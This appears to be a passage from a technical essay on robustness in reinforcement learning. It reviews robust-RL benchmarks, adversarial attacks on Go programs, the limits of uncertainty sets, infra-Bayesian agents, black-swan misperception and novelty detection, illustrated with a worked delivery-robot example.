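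The tests cover 273 perturbation configurations, each a particular disturbance of a particular size. The main comparison uses 220 of them to test 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms on walking, manipulation, navigation and driving. Another 44 compare kinds of disturbance on Hopper, and the remaining 9 include combined shifts.

In the main comparison, Chen and colleagues changed one quantity at a time and grouped the settings into four levels, from Q1 to Q4. For the three walking robots, they scaled gravity, body shape and motor strength by 0.9 or 1.1 at Q1 and by 0.6 or 1.4 at Q4. The levels are less regular elsewhere. In one maze task, a motor strength of 0.8 is in Q1 and 1.2 is in Q2, although both are equally far from normal. The same task includes several kinds of adversarial interference with the robot's actions, which have no common scale.

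One of the robust algorithms, DR-SAC, combines domain randomisation with SAC, a standard off-policy algorithm. On the walking tasks, its training varied the same three quantities between 0.9 and 1.1. Q1 therefore lies at the edge of the training range, and the other levels lie beyond it.

To compare tasks, Chen and colleagues converted every return R to a score:

S = 100 × (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

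The score is 0 at R_min, usually the return of a random policy, and 100 at R_max, a high reference return such as an expert's. On Hopper, R_min is −20 and R_max is 3,234, so a return of 1,607 scores 50. Each algorithm was trained from five random seeds, and every trained policy was run for 20 episodes in each configuration. The scores were then averaged over configurations, quantities and tasks.

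These averages don't measure the worst case, which many of the robust methods were designed to improve. A policy that scores 90 in one configuration and 10 in another gets the same average as one that scores 50 in both.

Robust algorithms scored higher than standard ones at every level, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points at Q1 to 5.1 at Q4. Both groups' scores fell markedly as the shifts grew.

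Part of this lead comes from the algorithms the robust methods build on. The table compares each family of robust methods with its own base algorithms and with the average of all six standard algorithms. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Family of robust methods | Gain over own base algorithm | Gain over the standard average |
|---|---|---|
| Online, with a changed learning rule | +5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | +9.5 |
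| Online, with a varied training environment | +6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | +9.6 |
| Offline, with a changed learning rule | +3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | +2.9 |
| Offline, with changed data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | +7.6 |
| Offline, with a generative model of the dynamics | +2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | +9.8 |

The generative methods allow the clearest comparison because all three build on the same offline algorithm, IQL. They beat the standard average by 9.8 points but IQL by only 2.5, so about three quarters of their lead comes from IQL. In each of the other offline families, only one method had a matching base algorithm. The standard average is also a rough baseline, since it mixes two online algorithms with four offline ones that were tested on partly different tasks.

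The online gains are larger, but unequal training may explain some of them. Two of the three methods behind the figure of 5.5 train against a learned observation adversary. Chen and colleagues kept these methods' original settings, which gave them about 5 million training steps, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO.

### Intended and actual strengths

Chen and colleagues tested whether a method built for sensor errors is the best at handling them. They used Hopper, with errors in observations and actions, changes in dynamics, and delays. Some of the changes happened during an episode. In one test, the motors lost a fifth of their strength over 1,000 steps (about eight seconds). In another, a force of 60 newtons hit the torso every 250 steps.

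DR-SAC did best under changed dynamics, its intended target, but it also did best when actions were delayed, which its training had not included. ATLA-SA-PPO, which combines a learned observation adversary with memory and a penalty on changes in the policy, did best under both observation and action errors. Among the offline methods, the best performer depended on the source of the shift. Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's claimed target does not reliably predict where it will do best. For the two online leaders, the claimed target was a fair but incomplete guide, and an engineer who relied on it alone would have overlooked DR-SAC for a robot with slow controls.

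Combined shifts were much harder. Chen and colleagues tested the strongest online method, ATLA-SA-PPO, and the strongest offline one, RORL, using shift ranges from two earlier robotics projects. On Hopper, friction, mass, motor strength, pushes, motor noise and delay varied together. On Pusher, where an arm pushes an object to a goal, the test also included sensor noise and a goal moved by 0.25 metres. Both methods fell below half their nominal scores. Changed dynamics lowered scores the most on both tasks, while delay alone reduced the Hopper score by about two thirds and the moved goal reduced the Pusher score by about a quarter.

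The Pusher result is hard to interpret because the ranges are so wide. The mass of the arm's links could be from 0.03 to 32 times normal, and joint damping up to 1,800 times normal. A low score under such conditions is weak evidence of how the arm would perform with a few moderate errors at once.

The tests on a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1, come closest to the procedure for the delivery robot. They include 6 settings inside the reference training ranges, 18 on the boundary and 5 beyond it. For example, training delays ranged from 20 to 60 milliseconds, and one test used a delay of 80 milliseconds. Under the two policies with the highest returns, the robot stayed upright in only about a quarter of episodes when its actions were delayed.

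Measuring only the success rate can hide differences in safety between policies. On a second robot, an arm that opens a drawer, two policies succeeded 99.6% of the time under conditions beyond the training ranges. The one trained with domain randomisation alone exceeded the safety budget for the arm's joints in every episode. The other, trained with a method that penalises uncertain safety outcomes, stayed within the budget in 84% of episodes.

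Chen and colleagues also tested a vision-language-action policy that puts a battery into a computer mouse. It kept 95% of its nominal performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 33% under the heaviest blur. The blur altered the image by 13%, while a change in brightness altered it seven times as much but barely reduced performance. Korkmaz likewise found in Atari games that the distance between the original and altered images was a poor predictor of how much performance fell.

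In logs from the physical robot, the delay was 83 milliseconds and the command noise was 0.020 radians, which both match Q2 in these tests. Q1 is therefore too mild, while Q3 and Q4 leave a margin. Most of the other ranges in the comparison have not been matched to a measured system.

### Three other benchmarks

The *Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite*, published by Zouitine and co-authors in 2024, contains six simulated control tasks and varies physical parameters and external forces. Testers can report either the average or the worst performance as the environment shifts, and the worst is closer to the max-min objective.

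*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 60 tasks and lets testers disturb observations, rewards, actions and the environment. Testers also choose how often a disturbance occurs and whether it is present during training or only afterwards. In the paper's experiments with PPO on HalfCheetah, noise did the most harm when the agent had not trained with it. OMPO, an algorithm designed for changing dynamics, lost much of its performance when gravity and wind varied, or when the robot's body changed shape.

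Gu and colleagues also used a large language model as an adversary, which received the agent's current state and reward and returned an altered state. This hurt PPO more than uniform random noise in the same range, and attacks every 100 steps did more damage than attacks every 500. However, they told the model only to revise the state slightly when the reward rose, and they did not train it against the policy, so the results give little indication of how bad the worst attack would be.

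*OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which one to five simulated robot hands play the piano. Its robustness tests vary observations, actions, rewards, gravity, the friction between fingers and keys, and the starting position of the hands. Errors in the actions and starting positions hurt PPO most, and its performance fell as more disturbances were combined. This ranking depends on the sizes tested. At the highest level, a hand starts up to 50 millimetres out of place, while gravity changes by about 15%, and these errors are not obviously equally large.

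In a comparison under noisy actions and rewards, standard SAC stayed among the best performers, while EPPO, which Xu and colleagues class as a robust method, did worst. A method classed as robust therefore still needs to be compared with a good standard method.

They added noise to the observations of two agents controlling four hands. The reward barely changed, so a tester who looked only at the reward would have called these agents robust, but the F1 score, which counts both wrong keys and missed notes, fell from about 0.29 to 0.15. The reward can stay high while the music gets worse because it also includes terms for moving the fingers towards the right keys and for saving energy.

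The table compares the four benchmarks and shows which tests come closest to a qualitative change, where a kind of thing appears or disappears.

| Benchmark | What it varies | Tests closest to qualitative change |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite | Physical parameters, external forces | None |
| Robust Gymnasium | Observations, rewards, actions, environment | An interfering second arm; doors and objects with a new position or colour |
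| RobustRLlib | The same four, plus delays, appearance and task meaning | Delays; blur and changed colours; a moved goal |
| OmniPiano | Observations, actions, rewards, gravity, friction, hand position | None |

The interfering arm comes closest, because it adds an actor that can respond to the robot. Gu and colleagues provide a task in which such an arm hinders another from opening a door, but their main experiments use other tasks. In those, the distance of a door and the height of its handle changed together, as did the position and colour of an object the robot had to lift. RSC, a method that trains agents to ignore misleading correlations, earned steadier rewards on these tasks than two other robust methods.

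Delays change how the task works, because the robot's next movement depends on earlier commands as well as its current state. The tester still describes a delay in milliseconds, a moved goal by a distance and a blur by a radius. None of these tests requires an action the policy doesn't already have.

### New opponents in Go

The board game Go allows a stricter test of defences against an adversary, because its rules never change, every legal position and move is known in advance, and the best programs are far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2023) trained attackers against a fixed copy of KataGo, one of these programs. The attackers won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings where its play is superhuman.

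The adversaries played Go badly enough that amateurs could beat them. Their most effective strategy against KataGo was to lure it into building a ring of stones, which it wrongly evaluated as safe until it was too late to save the stones. Human experts learned to win the same way without a computer's help.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences. The first, already adopted by KataGo's developers, added hand-made examples of the ring attack to the program's training. The second used repeated rounds in which new attackers trained against KataGo and it then learned to beat them. The third was a new program with a different type of neural network. Some of these defences worked against known attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91% of games against the first, 81% against the second and 78% against the third.

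Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring strategy. The programs had learned to resist the examples they had seen without learning a general way to evaluate such positions. Someone who tested them only against the old attackers would have found a large improvement and might have considered the problem solved.

A designer can specify an uncertainty set in advance, but training may cover only part of it. In Go, the full set of opponents is every possible way of choosing legal moves, yet training covered only the small part that people or earlier attackers had found. A neural network policy for a robot may likewise fail in parts of its uncertainty set that training missed, even if the set contains the real environment.

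The comparison is limited because the attackers in Go played many games to find a weakness, whereas wind and ice occur regardless of a robot's weaknesses. A rare weakness is therefore less urgent to fix in a delivery robot than in a system that people have a reason to attack. For a system of the second kind, the tester should train new adversaries after each repair instead of reusing the old ones.

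### What a pass supports

Passing a test supports a claim only about the quantities and ranges tested, which the tester chose. The engineer can say that, in her simulator, the delivery robot earns at least 7.34 on average when each bridge fails with a probability of at most 0.143 and the far customer pays 10. She can add that if the customer paid 9 and the failure probability were 0.143, the local parcel would be the better choice. None of her tests included a locked gate on the second bridge, so they don't show how the robot would perform with one.

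She also chose the simulator and the measure of success, and the piano and drawer results show how a poor measure can hide a failure. The number of trials also limits the claim. If a robot completes 100 trials without an accident, its true accident rate could still be as high as about 3%.

The engineer can make her choices less arbitrary by taking the ranges from logs of the physical system and asking someone who did not train the policy to select some of the tests. That person should keep the tests secret until training ends. If the engineer adjusts the policy after seeing a test result, that test has become part of the training, and she needs a new one to find out whether the adjustment works beyond the case that prompted it.

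## Deciding whether a change can be described by an uncertainty set

Now that the delivery robot's engineer has thought of a locked gate, she can add one to her tests. It is less clear whether any uncertainty set could have protected the robot before she thought of it. Lehman and colleagues argue from four premises that the usual sets give little protection against such changes.

1. People, firms and other agents keep creating new kinds of situation, and nobody can list them all in advance.
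2. Nearly all robust methods require the designer to state in numbers how the rewards, dynamics, observations or actions may vary.
3. Varying these numbers can't represent a new kind of thing, such as a new type of actor.
4. There is no theoretical reason to expect a neural network to act sensibly far outside the situations in its training.

They conclude that a policy can be robust over its whole uncertainty set and still fail when something of a new kind appears. By their standard, a robust agent should succeed in situations nobody foresaw, or at least fail gracefully.

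Premise 1 is hard to dispute for a robot in a city, but weaker for a robot arm behind a factory fence. Premise 2 fits the methods described so far. Premise 4 is the most open to challenge, because networks sometimes cope with disturbances missing from their training, as DR-SAC did with delayed actions. Lehman and colleagues accept that very broad training data can prepare a model for most everyday situations, and they call the failures of current models a moving target. Premise 3 follows from the definition of a robust MDP, so it doesn't depend on the abilities of any particular model.

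### What all members of a set share

Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, define a robust MDP by a list of states S, a list of actions A, the rewards, the number of steps, a nominal kernel and a rule that assigns a set of kernels to it. Every kernel in that set has the form

P : S × A → Δ(S)

where Δ(S) contains all probability distributions over the states in S. The kernels are therefore tables with the same rows and columns, and only the entries differ. A set of reward functions has the same limitation, since each function assigns numbers to the same states and actions, often through weights on the same features. A state for a closed bridge would add both rows and a column to every table. Increasing the radius changes the permitted entries but never the shape of the table.

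Under this restriction, the designer must list a change in advance, but it need not have happened before. She can list a locked gate even if the gate has never been locked, give it a nominal probability of zero, and use a total variation ball, which still lets the adversary lock it. She can turn any qualitative change she has thought of into a quantitative one this way. The argument therefore shows a limit on foresight more than a limit on the mathematics. Lehman and colleagues similarly complain that robust methods rely on the experimenter to anticipate every kind of variation.

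Some unforeseen events need no new entry in the lists. For example, a loose plank that makes the robot fall more often has the same effect as a stronger wind. If some kernel and reward function on the existing lists would give every policy the same return as it gets in the changed world, a large enough uncertainty set can include the change, and the worst-case guarantee will cover it. The designer should also check whether an unlisted action or observation would allow a much better policy, because only a new model can provide that improvement.

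### Four questions for the designer

| Question | Example | What a larger set can do |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a new state that calls for a different response? | The first bridge is up | Allow more failures, but on every trip |
| Does a good response need a new action? | Waiting for the bridge to come down | Nothing |
| Does another actor adapt to the robot? | A second robot learns when the first one crosses | Cover reactions that lead to listed outcomes |
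| Does the return depend on a fact nobody listed? | The local customer may move away | Cover it if the designer lets that payment vary |

When a change only adds a new action, the old guarantee still holds. If a ferry starts to run and the bridges stay as they were, for example, the robot merely misses an opportunity. The guarantee fails when the change also makes the old actions worse.

A state-action rectangular set can cover an actor that adapts, because the adversary may change its choice from trip to trip. If a second robot's reactions only make crossings fail more often, the set covers them up to the permitted limit. Lu and colleagues use a broader model, the robust Markov game, in which an opponent has its own list of actions and the transition probabilities are also uncertain. However, neither model covers a second robot that starts stealing parcels if no listed outcome or action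 represents theft.

### When a bridge is up

Suppose the city starts raising the first bridge for boats, and the bridge is up on 30% of the robot's trips. The robot's model has no state for a raised bridge and no action for waiting. If the robot drives on anyway, the crossing fails and the trip ends with a payment of 0. The first crossing now succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so the long route is worth 0.63 × 9 = 5.67.

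The engineer could enlarge the uncertainty set until the first bridge may fail with probability 1. The robust policy would then choose the local parcel and earn 7, which is better than 5.67, so the larger set does protect the robot. But the robot would also stay at home on the 70% of trips when the bridge is down. Because it would no longer cross, its log would never contain evidence that most crossings still succeed.

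| The engineer's response | Average pay per trip |
|---|---|
| Keep the nominal policy | 5.67 |
| Enlarge the uncertainty set | 7.00 |
| Add a state that shows whether the bridge is up | 7.77 |
| Add that state and an action for waiting | 8.10 |

With only the new state added, the robot crosses when the bridge is down and delivers the local parcel when it is up. If the robot can also wait without a penalty, it can collect the full 8.1 on every trip. Waiting is still the better choice at a raised bridge if the penalty is less than 1.1.

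The enlarged set describes the harm correctly, because the robot is certain to fail if it drives onto a raised bridge. But every model in the set has the same actions, so the set can't add one that would solve the problem. Even the best worst-case policy has to choose between driving on and giving up.

### When the local customer leaves

Now suppose the bridges work as the nominal model predicts, but the local customer has moved away. A robust robot that allows for failure probabilities up to 0.2 still chooses the local parcel and earns 0. The nominal robot crosses and earns 8.1. Even if each bridge failed with probability 0.2, crossing would earn 6.4. The worst-case return of 7 was wrong because the engineer had allowed the failure probabilities to vary but not the local payment.

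This is a general danger of optimising for the worst case, because the optimisation favours plans that depend on quantities the designer has treated as certain. Here it made the robot's whole income depend on the one payment she hadn't questioned. Lehman and colleagues warn that optimising against the risks in a model can increase the risks outside it. They cite the subprime mortgage crisis of 2007, which they attribute partly to the false assumption that defaults on risky loans could not become highly correlated. Optimising for the worst case can also help, however. If the far customer had moved instead, the robust robot would have earned 7 and the nominal one 0.

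Unlike the raised bridge, the missing customer requires no new state or action. The engineer can let the local payment range from 0 to 7. In the worst case, the local parcel pays 0 and crossing earns 6.4, so the robot sets out. But if she also lets the payments from the far customer and the island shop fall to 0, every plan has a worst-case return of 0, and the max-min rule gives no reason to prefer one to another.

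### What happens when the set contains everything

One might hope to avoid these omissions by allowing every possible kernel. A total variation radius of 1 does this, because it lets the adversary move all the probability to any listed state. Suppose the immediate reward r(s, a) depends only on the current state and action. The robust Bellman equation becomes

v(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over s′ of v(s′) }

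The last term is the same for every action, since the adversary can always send the agent to the worst state. The agent therefore chooses the action with the highest immediate reward, regardless of the state that follows. Lu and colleagues exclude a radius of 1 for a related reason, noting that the agent would then need no samples.

An agent trained against an uncertainty set meant to cover every disaster has no reason to prepare for any of them. For example, a robot would never stop to charge its battery, because charging earns no immediate reward and the adversary could empty the battery at the next step.

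The loss of foresight is gradual. As noted earlier, a larger total variation radius ρ brings the values of different states closer together. For a process of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, Lu and colleagues show that the values of two states can differ by at most

[ 1 − (1 − ρ)ᴴ ] / ρ

The table gives this limit for a process of 100 steps.

| Total variation radius | Largest possible difference between two states |
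|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 63 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |

With a radius of 0.1, reaching a good state instead of a bad one can never be worth more than about ten times the highest one-step reward, even with 100 steps left. A large radius therefore makes the agent short-sighted, much as a low discount factor does.

In other problems, a large set makes the agent avoid risk altogether. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Black Swan Hypothesis* that worst-case methods become impractical if designers enlarge the set to include rare disasters, because the policies may avoid all risky activities or adopt extreme safety measures. The delivery robot that stays at home is an example. Whether the policy avoids risk or is only short-sighted depends on which actions give immediate reward.

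### States that training never reaches

Even when a state is listed, the agent may not be able to learn what to do there. Lu and colleagues study a learner that can act only in the training environment but must do well in every environment within a total variation ball around it. They prove that this is impossible without further assumptions, because the adversary may lead the agent to states that training never visits, a problem they call the curse of support shift.

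Their proof uses a process with three steps, two actions, and two states called good and bad. The agent earns 1 for each step in the good state and 0 for each step in the bad one. In training, it starts in the good state and always stays there. From the bad state, one action leads back to the good state with probability p and the other with a lower probability q. The environment has two versions, which differ only in which action is better. Since the agent never visits the bad state in training, its data are the same in both versions.

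In the worst case, the adversary moves the agent from the good state to the bad one with probability ρ. The agent then needs to know which action is better. Choosing the wrong one lowers the worst-case return by ρ(p − q). Any learning algorithm loses at least half this amount per episode, on average, in one of the two versions.

Suppose p is 0.8, q is 0.2 and the radius is 0.1. The best worst-case return is then 2.78, and the unavoidable loss is at least 0.03 per episode. This is small, but it never shrinks. After a million training episodes, the total is at least 30,000. By building longer versions of the same process, Lu and colleagues prove that the total loss over K episodes of H steps can grow at least in proportion to

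ρ · H · K

The loss is measured against the best worst-case return, not against the best return in the training environment, where this agent does perfectly well.

A tiny chance of visiting the bad state would hardly help. If that chance were 2⁻ᴴ per step, an agent with a horizon of H = 30 steps would visit it about once in a billion steps. A simulator that can start in any listed state solves the problem, because the engineer can start the agent in the bad state and train it there. For the delivery robot, she might start some training runs in places the robot would reach only after an accident.

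The difficulty also disappears if the worst state has a robust value of 0, an assumption Lu and colleagues call vanishing minimal value. When the adversary sends the agent to such a state, no choice there can improve the worst case, so the agent has nothing to learn from visiting it. The assumption holds if there are states from which the agent can earn no further reward, such as when the delivery robot falls into the river and its trip ends.

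Under this assumption, the worst-case value over the total variation ball equals 1 − ρ times the worst-case value over the set of distributions that give no next state more than 1/(1 − ρ) times its nominal probability. These distributions therefore give zero probability to any next state that is impossible in training.

The two calculations agree for the first bridge. With a radius of 0.1 and an island worth 9, the adversary raises the failure probability from 0.1 to 0.2, so crossing is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. In the other set, the adversary can raise the failure probability only to 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. Crossing is then worth about 0.889 × 9 = 8, and multiplying by 0.9 gives 7.2 again.

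Lu and colleagues use this result to build an algorithm that learns a nearly optimal robust policy from training episodes alone. The algorithm suits problems where the worst outcome is final. The assumption fails when the agent could still recover some reward from the worst state, which is also when knowing how to act there would be most useful.

### Whether raw images cover every event

Someone might object that these limits apply only to short, hand-made lists. If the robot's state is its camera image, then images of a raised bridge, a cow and a second robot are among the possible states. If its actions are motor commands, it can also wait by standing still. The lists would then contain many things the engineer never considered.

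This answers part of premise 3. With images and motor commands, a visible new object doesn't have to change the shape of the table. But the policy still has to learn what to do, so the difficulty moves to premise 4. There are more than 10¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible 84 × 84 greyscale images with 256 brightness levels, and training can include only a tiny fraction of them. The network will produce an action for any image, but the action may be arbitrary if nothing like that image appeared in training.

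Lehman and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to separate edible from deadly mushrooms by the size and thickness of their caps. If it finds an unfamiliar species whose features lie between those of known species, a network may interpolate and classify the mushroom as edible, but an agent that accounts for species missing from its list should probably not eat it. The right response depends on how harmful a mistake would be, which the image doesn't show.

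The engineer would also struggle to write down a useful uncertainty set over images. She would have to say how likely each next image is after each motor command, including images of objects she hasn't imagined. Someone would still have to decide how much it matters if the robot frightens the cow, since a reward that depends only on deliveries doesn't penalize this. Raw images therefore help with unlisted states, but the designer has to choose which outcomes to plan for and how to value them.

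### Giving a probability to everything

Milton Friedman argued that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, which would mean that unlisted possibilities pose no separate problem. Lehman and colleagues reply that someone must have a concept before they can estimate its probability. They quote the economists John Kay and Mervyn King: "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel." Similarly, a caveman has no basis for estimating when people will invent graphics processors, because he lacks the concept of a computer.

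A defender of Friedman can answer that the caveman could still assign a probability to "something I haven't thought of". Such a catch-all can be useful. Suppose the engineer gives it a probability c and assumes that payments will stay between 0 and 10 whatever happens. In the listed cases, crossing is worth 1.1 more than the local parcel. At worst, the unlisted event makes crossing pay 0 and the local parcel pay 10. The local parcel is then better only if

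10c > 1.1(1 − c)

which requires c to be above about 0.10. If she thinks an unlisted event is less likely than that, she can send the robot across without knowing what the event might be.

However, this answer depends heavily on the assumed limits. If an unlisted event could also cause damage of 100 during a crossing, the difference could be as large as 110, and c would have to be below about 0.01. She has to assume a limit on the damage from events she can't describe. The catch-all can help her choose a route in advance, but it doesn't specify what the robot should do when such an event happens, such as waiting at a raised bridge.

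Research papers sometimes use "Knightian uncertainty" for uncertainty that doesn't involve unlisted events. Li, Fei and Fei (2025), in *Randomized Optimal Control Problem via Reinforcement Learning under Knightian Uncertainty*, study a system driven by random noise whose volatility lies somewhere between two limits. The agent maximises its lowest expected return over the probability models that these limits allow. To estimate the limits, one can divide past data into batches and take the smallest and largest batch variances. For example, batches with variances of 0.8, 1.1 and 1.6 would give a range from 0.8 to 1.6.

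Li, Fei and Fei motivate their work partly with self-driving cars, which face road, traffic and weather conditions that past data can't fully capture. Their model represents such uncertainty as a range of volatility, which is an interval uncertainty set around a known kind of variation. This may suit gusts of wind or irregular traffic, but it can't represent a new type of vehicle that calls for a new manoeuvre.

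### What spare fuel can protect against

A more practical objection is that a margin for listed problems may also help with unlisted ones. Lehman and colleagues themselves give the example of an aeroplane that carries more fuel than it needs to reach its destination. The extra fuel is a slight disadvantage on a normal flight, but it gives the crew more options in many emergencies, including ones nobody has listed.

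Suppose the delivery robot's far trip uses 40 minutes of charge in calm weather and up to 52 minutes in the strongest wind the engineer allows for. A robot that always carries 52 minutes of charge can also make a 10-minute detour around roadworks on a calm day, even if nobody thought of roadworks, because wind and detours both use up charge. A similar overlap may explain why policies trained against pushes also worked when mass and friction were changed.

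The protection still depends on what the new event affects; extra charge, for example, won't open a locked gate. The engineer's allowance for bad bridges kept the robot at home with one customer, so it had no other income when that customer left. Spare charge, by contrast, keeps several actions available. A designer worried about unlisted events should therefore prefer margins that leave the robot with more options.

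Reinforcement learning won't necessarily discover such margins. If carrying extra charge reduces the return and the charge is never needed in training, a return-maximising agent will learn to do without it. The uncertainty set has to include some event, such as a strong headwind, that makes the extra charge worth carrying. The set also mustn't be so large that the adversary can empty the battery whatever the robot does. A set of moderate size can therefore give some protection against changes it doesn't include, but no theorem guarantees how much.

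### Hypotheses about whole histories

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decisions under uncertainty associated with Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, also avoids the shared table. Its hypotheses concern whole histories of actions and observations instead of transitions between listed states. A hypothesis may depend on the agent's policy, so the theory can represent an actor who predicts what the agent will do. The agent chooses the policy with the highest guaranteed value over the set of possibilities it considers.

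Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working version. It represents each possibility by a probability distribution μ over histories, a scale factor λ and an offset b. If f gives the return of each history, the value is

λ · E[ f ] + b

where the expectation is taken under μ. The agent uses the lowest such value to judge a policy.

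The offset keeps the agent's later decisions consistent with its original plan. Suppose one distribution gives rain a probability of 0.5, and the agent's plan has a return of 4 when it rains. After a dry morning, an ordinary Bayesian would discard the rainy histories. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps their contribution of 0.5 × 4 = 2 as an offset and scales the dry histories by 0.5. Before rescaling, it values the plan at 2 plus half the expected return in dry weather. It can therefore still compare distributions by the whole plan's expected return under each.

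Aryal and colleagues first tested the agent on two slot machines. One paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change at every step, even in response to the agent. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second machine, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4. Some Bayesian agents chose the first, but only because the experimenters had given them priors concentrated at a corner of the permitted range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that with a uniform prior, these agents would also have chosen the second machine. An agent using an ordinary reward interval would have made the same choice, so this test doesn't show an advantage over the robust methods described earlier.

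Their second test, Newcomb's problem, shows the difference more clearly. An agent can take a closed box alone or take both it and an open box that contains 1. A predictor has put 10 in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Taking only the closed box is better if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55, and the infra-Bayesian agent did so. A robust agent that treats the contents as unknown but unrelated to its policy would take both boxes, since this guarantees at least 1 instead of 0. Against a perfect predictor, it would earn 1, while the infra-Bayesian agent earns 10. However, the experimenters told their agent how the predictor worked and how accurate it was, so the agent didn't have to learn either.

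In the third test, one machine paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent didn't know which was which. In risky worlds, but not in safe ones, the better machine also had a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent didn't assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents had a prior. The table gives the median regret relative to the best policy for an agent that knew the true world.

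| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When most worlds were safe, its regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent with the right prior. It lost as much reward as it would have by choosing the worse machine 99 times, because it guarded against the risky worlds without considering how rare they were.

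These experiments answer only part of the argument by Lehman and colleagues. The agent could act without a prior, but the researchers had still listed the machines, the two kinds of world and the possible loss of 1,000. The system handles only problems where the state doesn't change, the number of outcomes is finite and the set of hypotheses is small, and its regret still grows linearly with the number of steps. The broader theory may allow hypotheses that describe only part of the world. But someone still has to specify the actions and observations that make up its histories, so an agent with no action for waiting still couldn't wait.

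### Black swans in an unchanging environment

Lee and colleagues argue that black swans, meaning rare events with severe consequences, can also occur in a stationary environment if people misjudge its rewards and probabilities. They define a state-action pair as a black swan of this kind if its true reward is lower than the perceived one by more than a chosen amount, and its true probability is small but positive while people perceive it as zero.

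Suppose the engineer's model includes a state in which the robot falls onto a boat. She gives this accident a probability of 0, because none appears in the log, and thinks it would cost 10. In fact, the robot hits a boat in one of every hundred failed crossings, at a cost of 1,000, but the staff record these accidents as ordinary failures. The bridges and boats have not changed, but her model gives the long route a value of 8.1 when its true value is 6.2.

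More data won't correct the error if the staff keep recording accidents in the same way. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that as an agent collects longer histories, its estimate approaches the value of the environment as people perceive it. Under certain conditions, the difference between that value and the true one stays above a positive limit, so ordinary confidence intervals would shrink around the wrong value.

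Testing may not reveal the error quickly either. The robot has about a 0.19% chance of hitting a boat on each trip, so 100 test trips would pass without a collision about 83% of the time. It would take about 365 trips to have an even chance of seeing at least one.

Lee and colleagues model misperception with cumulative prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains, losses and probabilities. In their insurance example, however, people pay 15 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000, an expected loss of 10. They give the rare loss too much weight, but it would be a black swan only if they ignored it. Misperception can therefore make a designer too cautious as well as too confident.

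These black swans differ from the qualitative changes that concern Lehman and colleagues, because Lee and colleagues assume that the real and perceived environments have the same states and actions. An uncertainty set can therefore describe these black swans. If the engineer allows an accident probability of up to 0.001 per crossing and a cost of up to 1,000, with the other numbers unchanged, the long route's worst-case return is 6.2 and the robot stays at home. But to allow for such accidents, she has to doubt an entry of zero that all her records seem to confirm.

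## Acting when a change falls outside the set

The engineer can add a state for a raised bridge only after someone has noticed that the bridge sometimes goes up. Until then, the robot has to manage with the policy and actions it already has. It needs to detect that its model no longer fits, limit the damage, and find another way to do the task. A person or program then has to revise the model to include the event. Researchers have built methods for each of these steps, mostly in small simulated worlds.

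### Noticing that the model no longer fits

An agent that knows what each of its actions should achieve can detect a change without knowing what kind to expect. *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) built such an agent for a 12 × 12 grid world modelled on Minecraft. The agent must make a pogo stick by breaking trees for logs, turning the logs into planks and sticks, making a tap to draw rubber from a tree, and combining the materials.

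The agent starts with a written description of each action, which lists what must be true beforehand and what will be true afterwards. For example, after breaking a tree, the agent should have a log. A planning program uses these descriptions to work out the whole sequence of actions. The agent checks the result of each action against its description and stops following the plan if the expected effect is missing.

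The experimenters then changed the environment. In one test, the agent could break trees only while holding an axe. In another, the crafting table was on fire and the agent had to spray water on it. The agent's check detected both changes, although nobody had written a rule about axes or fires.

In this grid world, a single failure is enough evidence of a change because actions always have the same effect. The delivery robot, however, fails one crossing in ten even when nothing has changed. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between an outlier, an unusual result from an unchanged environment, and a novelty, a sudden change in the environment itself. The robot has to collect several results to tell them apart.

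Suppose the engineer sets an alarm to go off if at least 5 crossings of the first bridge fail in a batch of 20. If nothing has changed, the alarm goes off for about 4% of batches. If the city starts raising the bridge on 30% of trips, the first crossing fails with probability 0.37, and the alarm goes off for about 91% of batches. By then, however, the robot will have earned about 27 less than it would have by delivering local parcels. A shorter batch would detect the change sooner but make the alarm less reliable.

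Agents can also look for change by learning to predict what they'll observe next and paying attention when the prediction is wrong. But they can mistake randomness for change. Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem, because an agent that seeks out prediction errors may keep watching a screen that shows random pictures.

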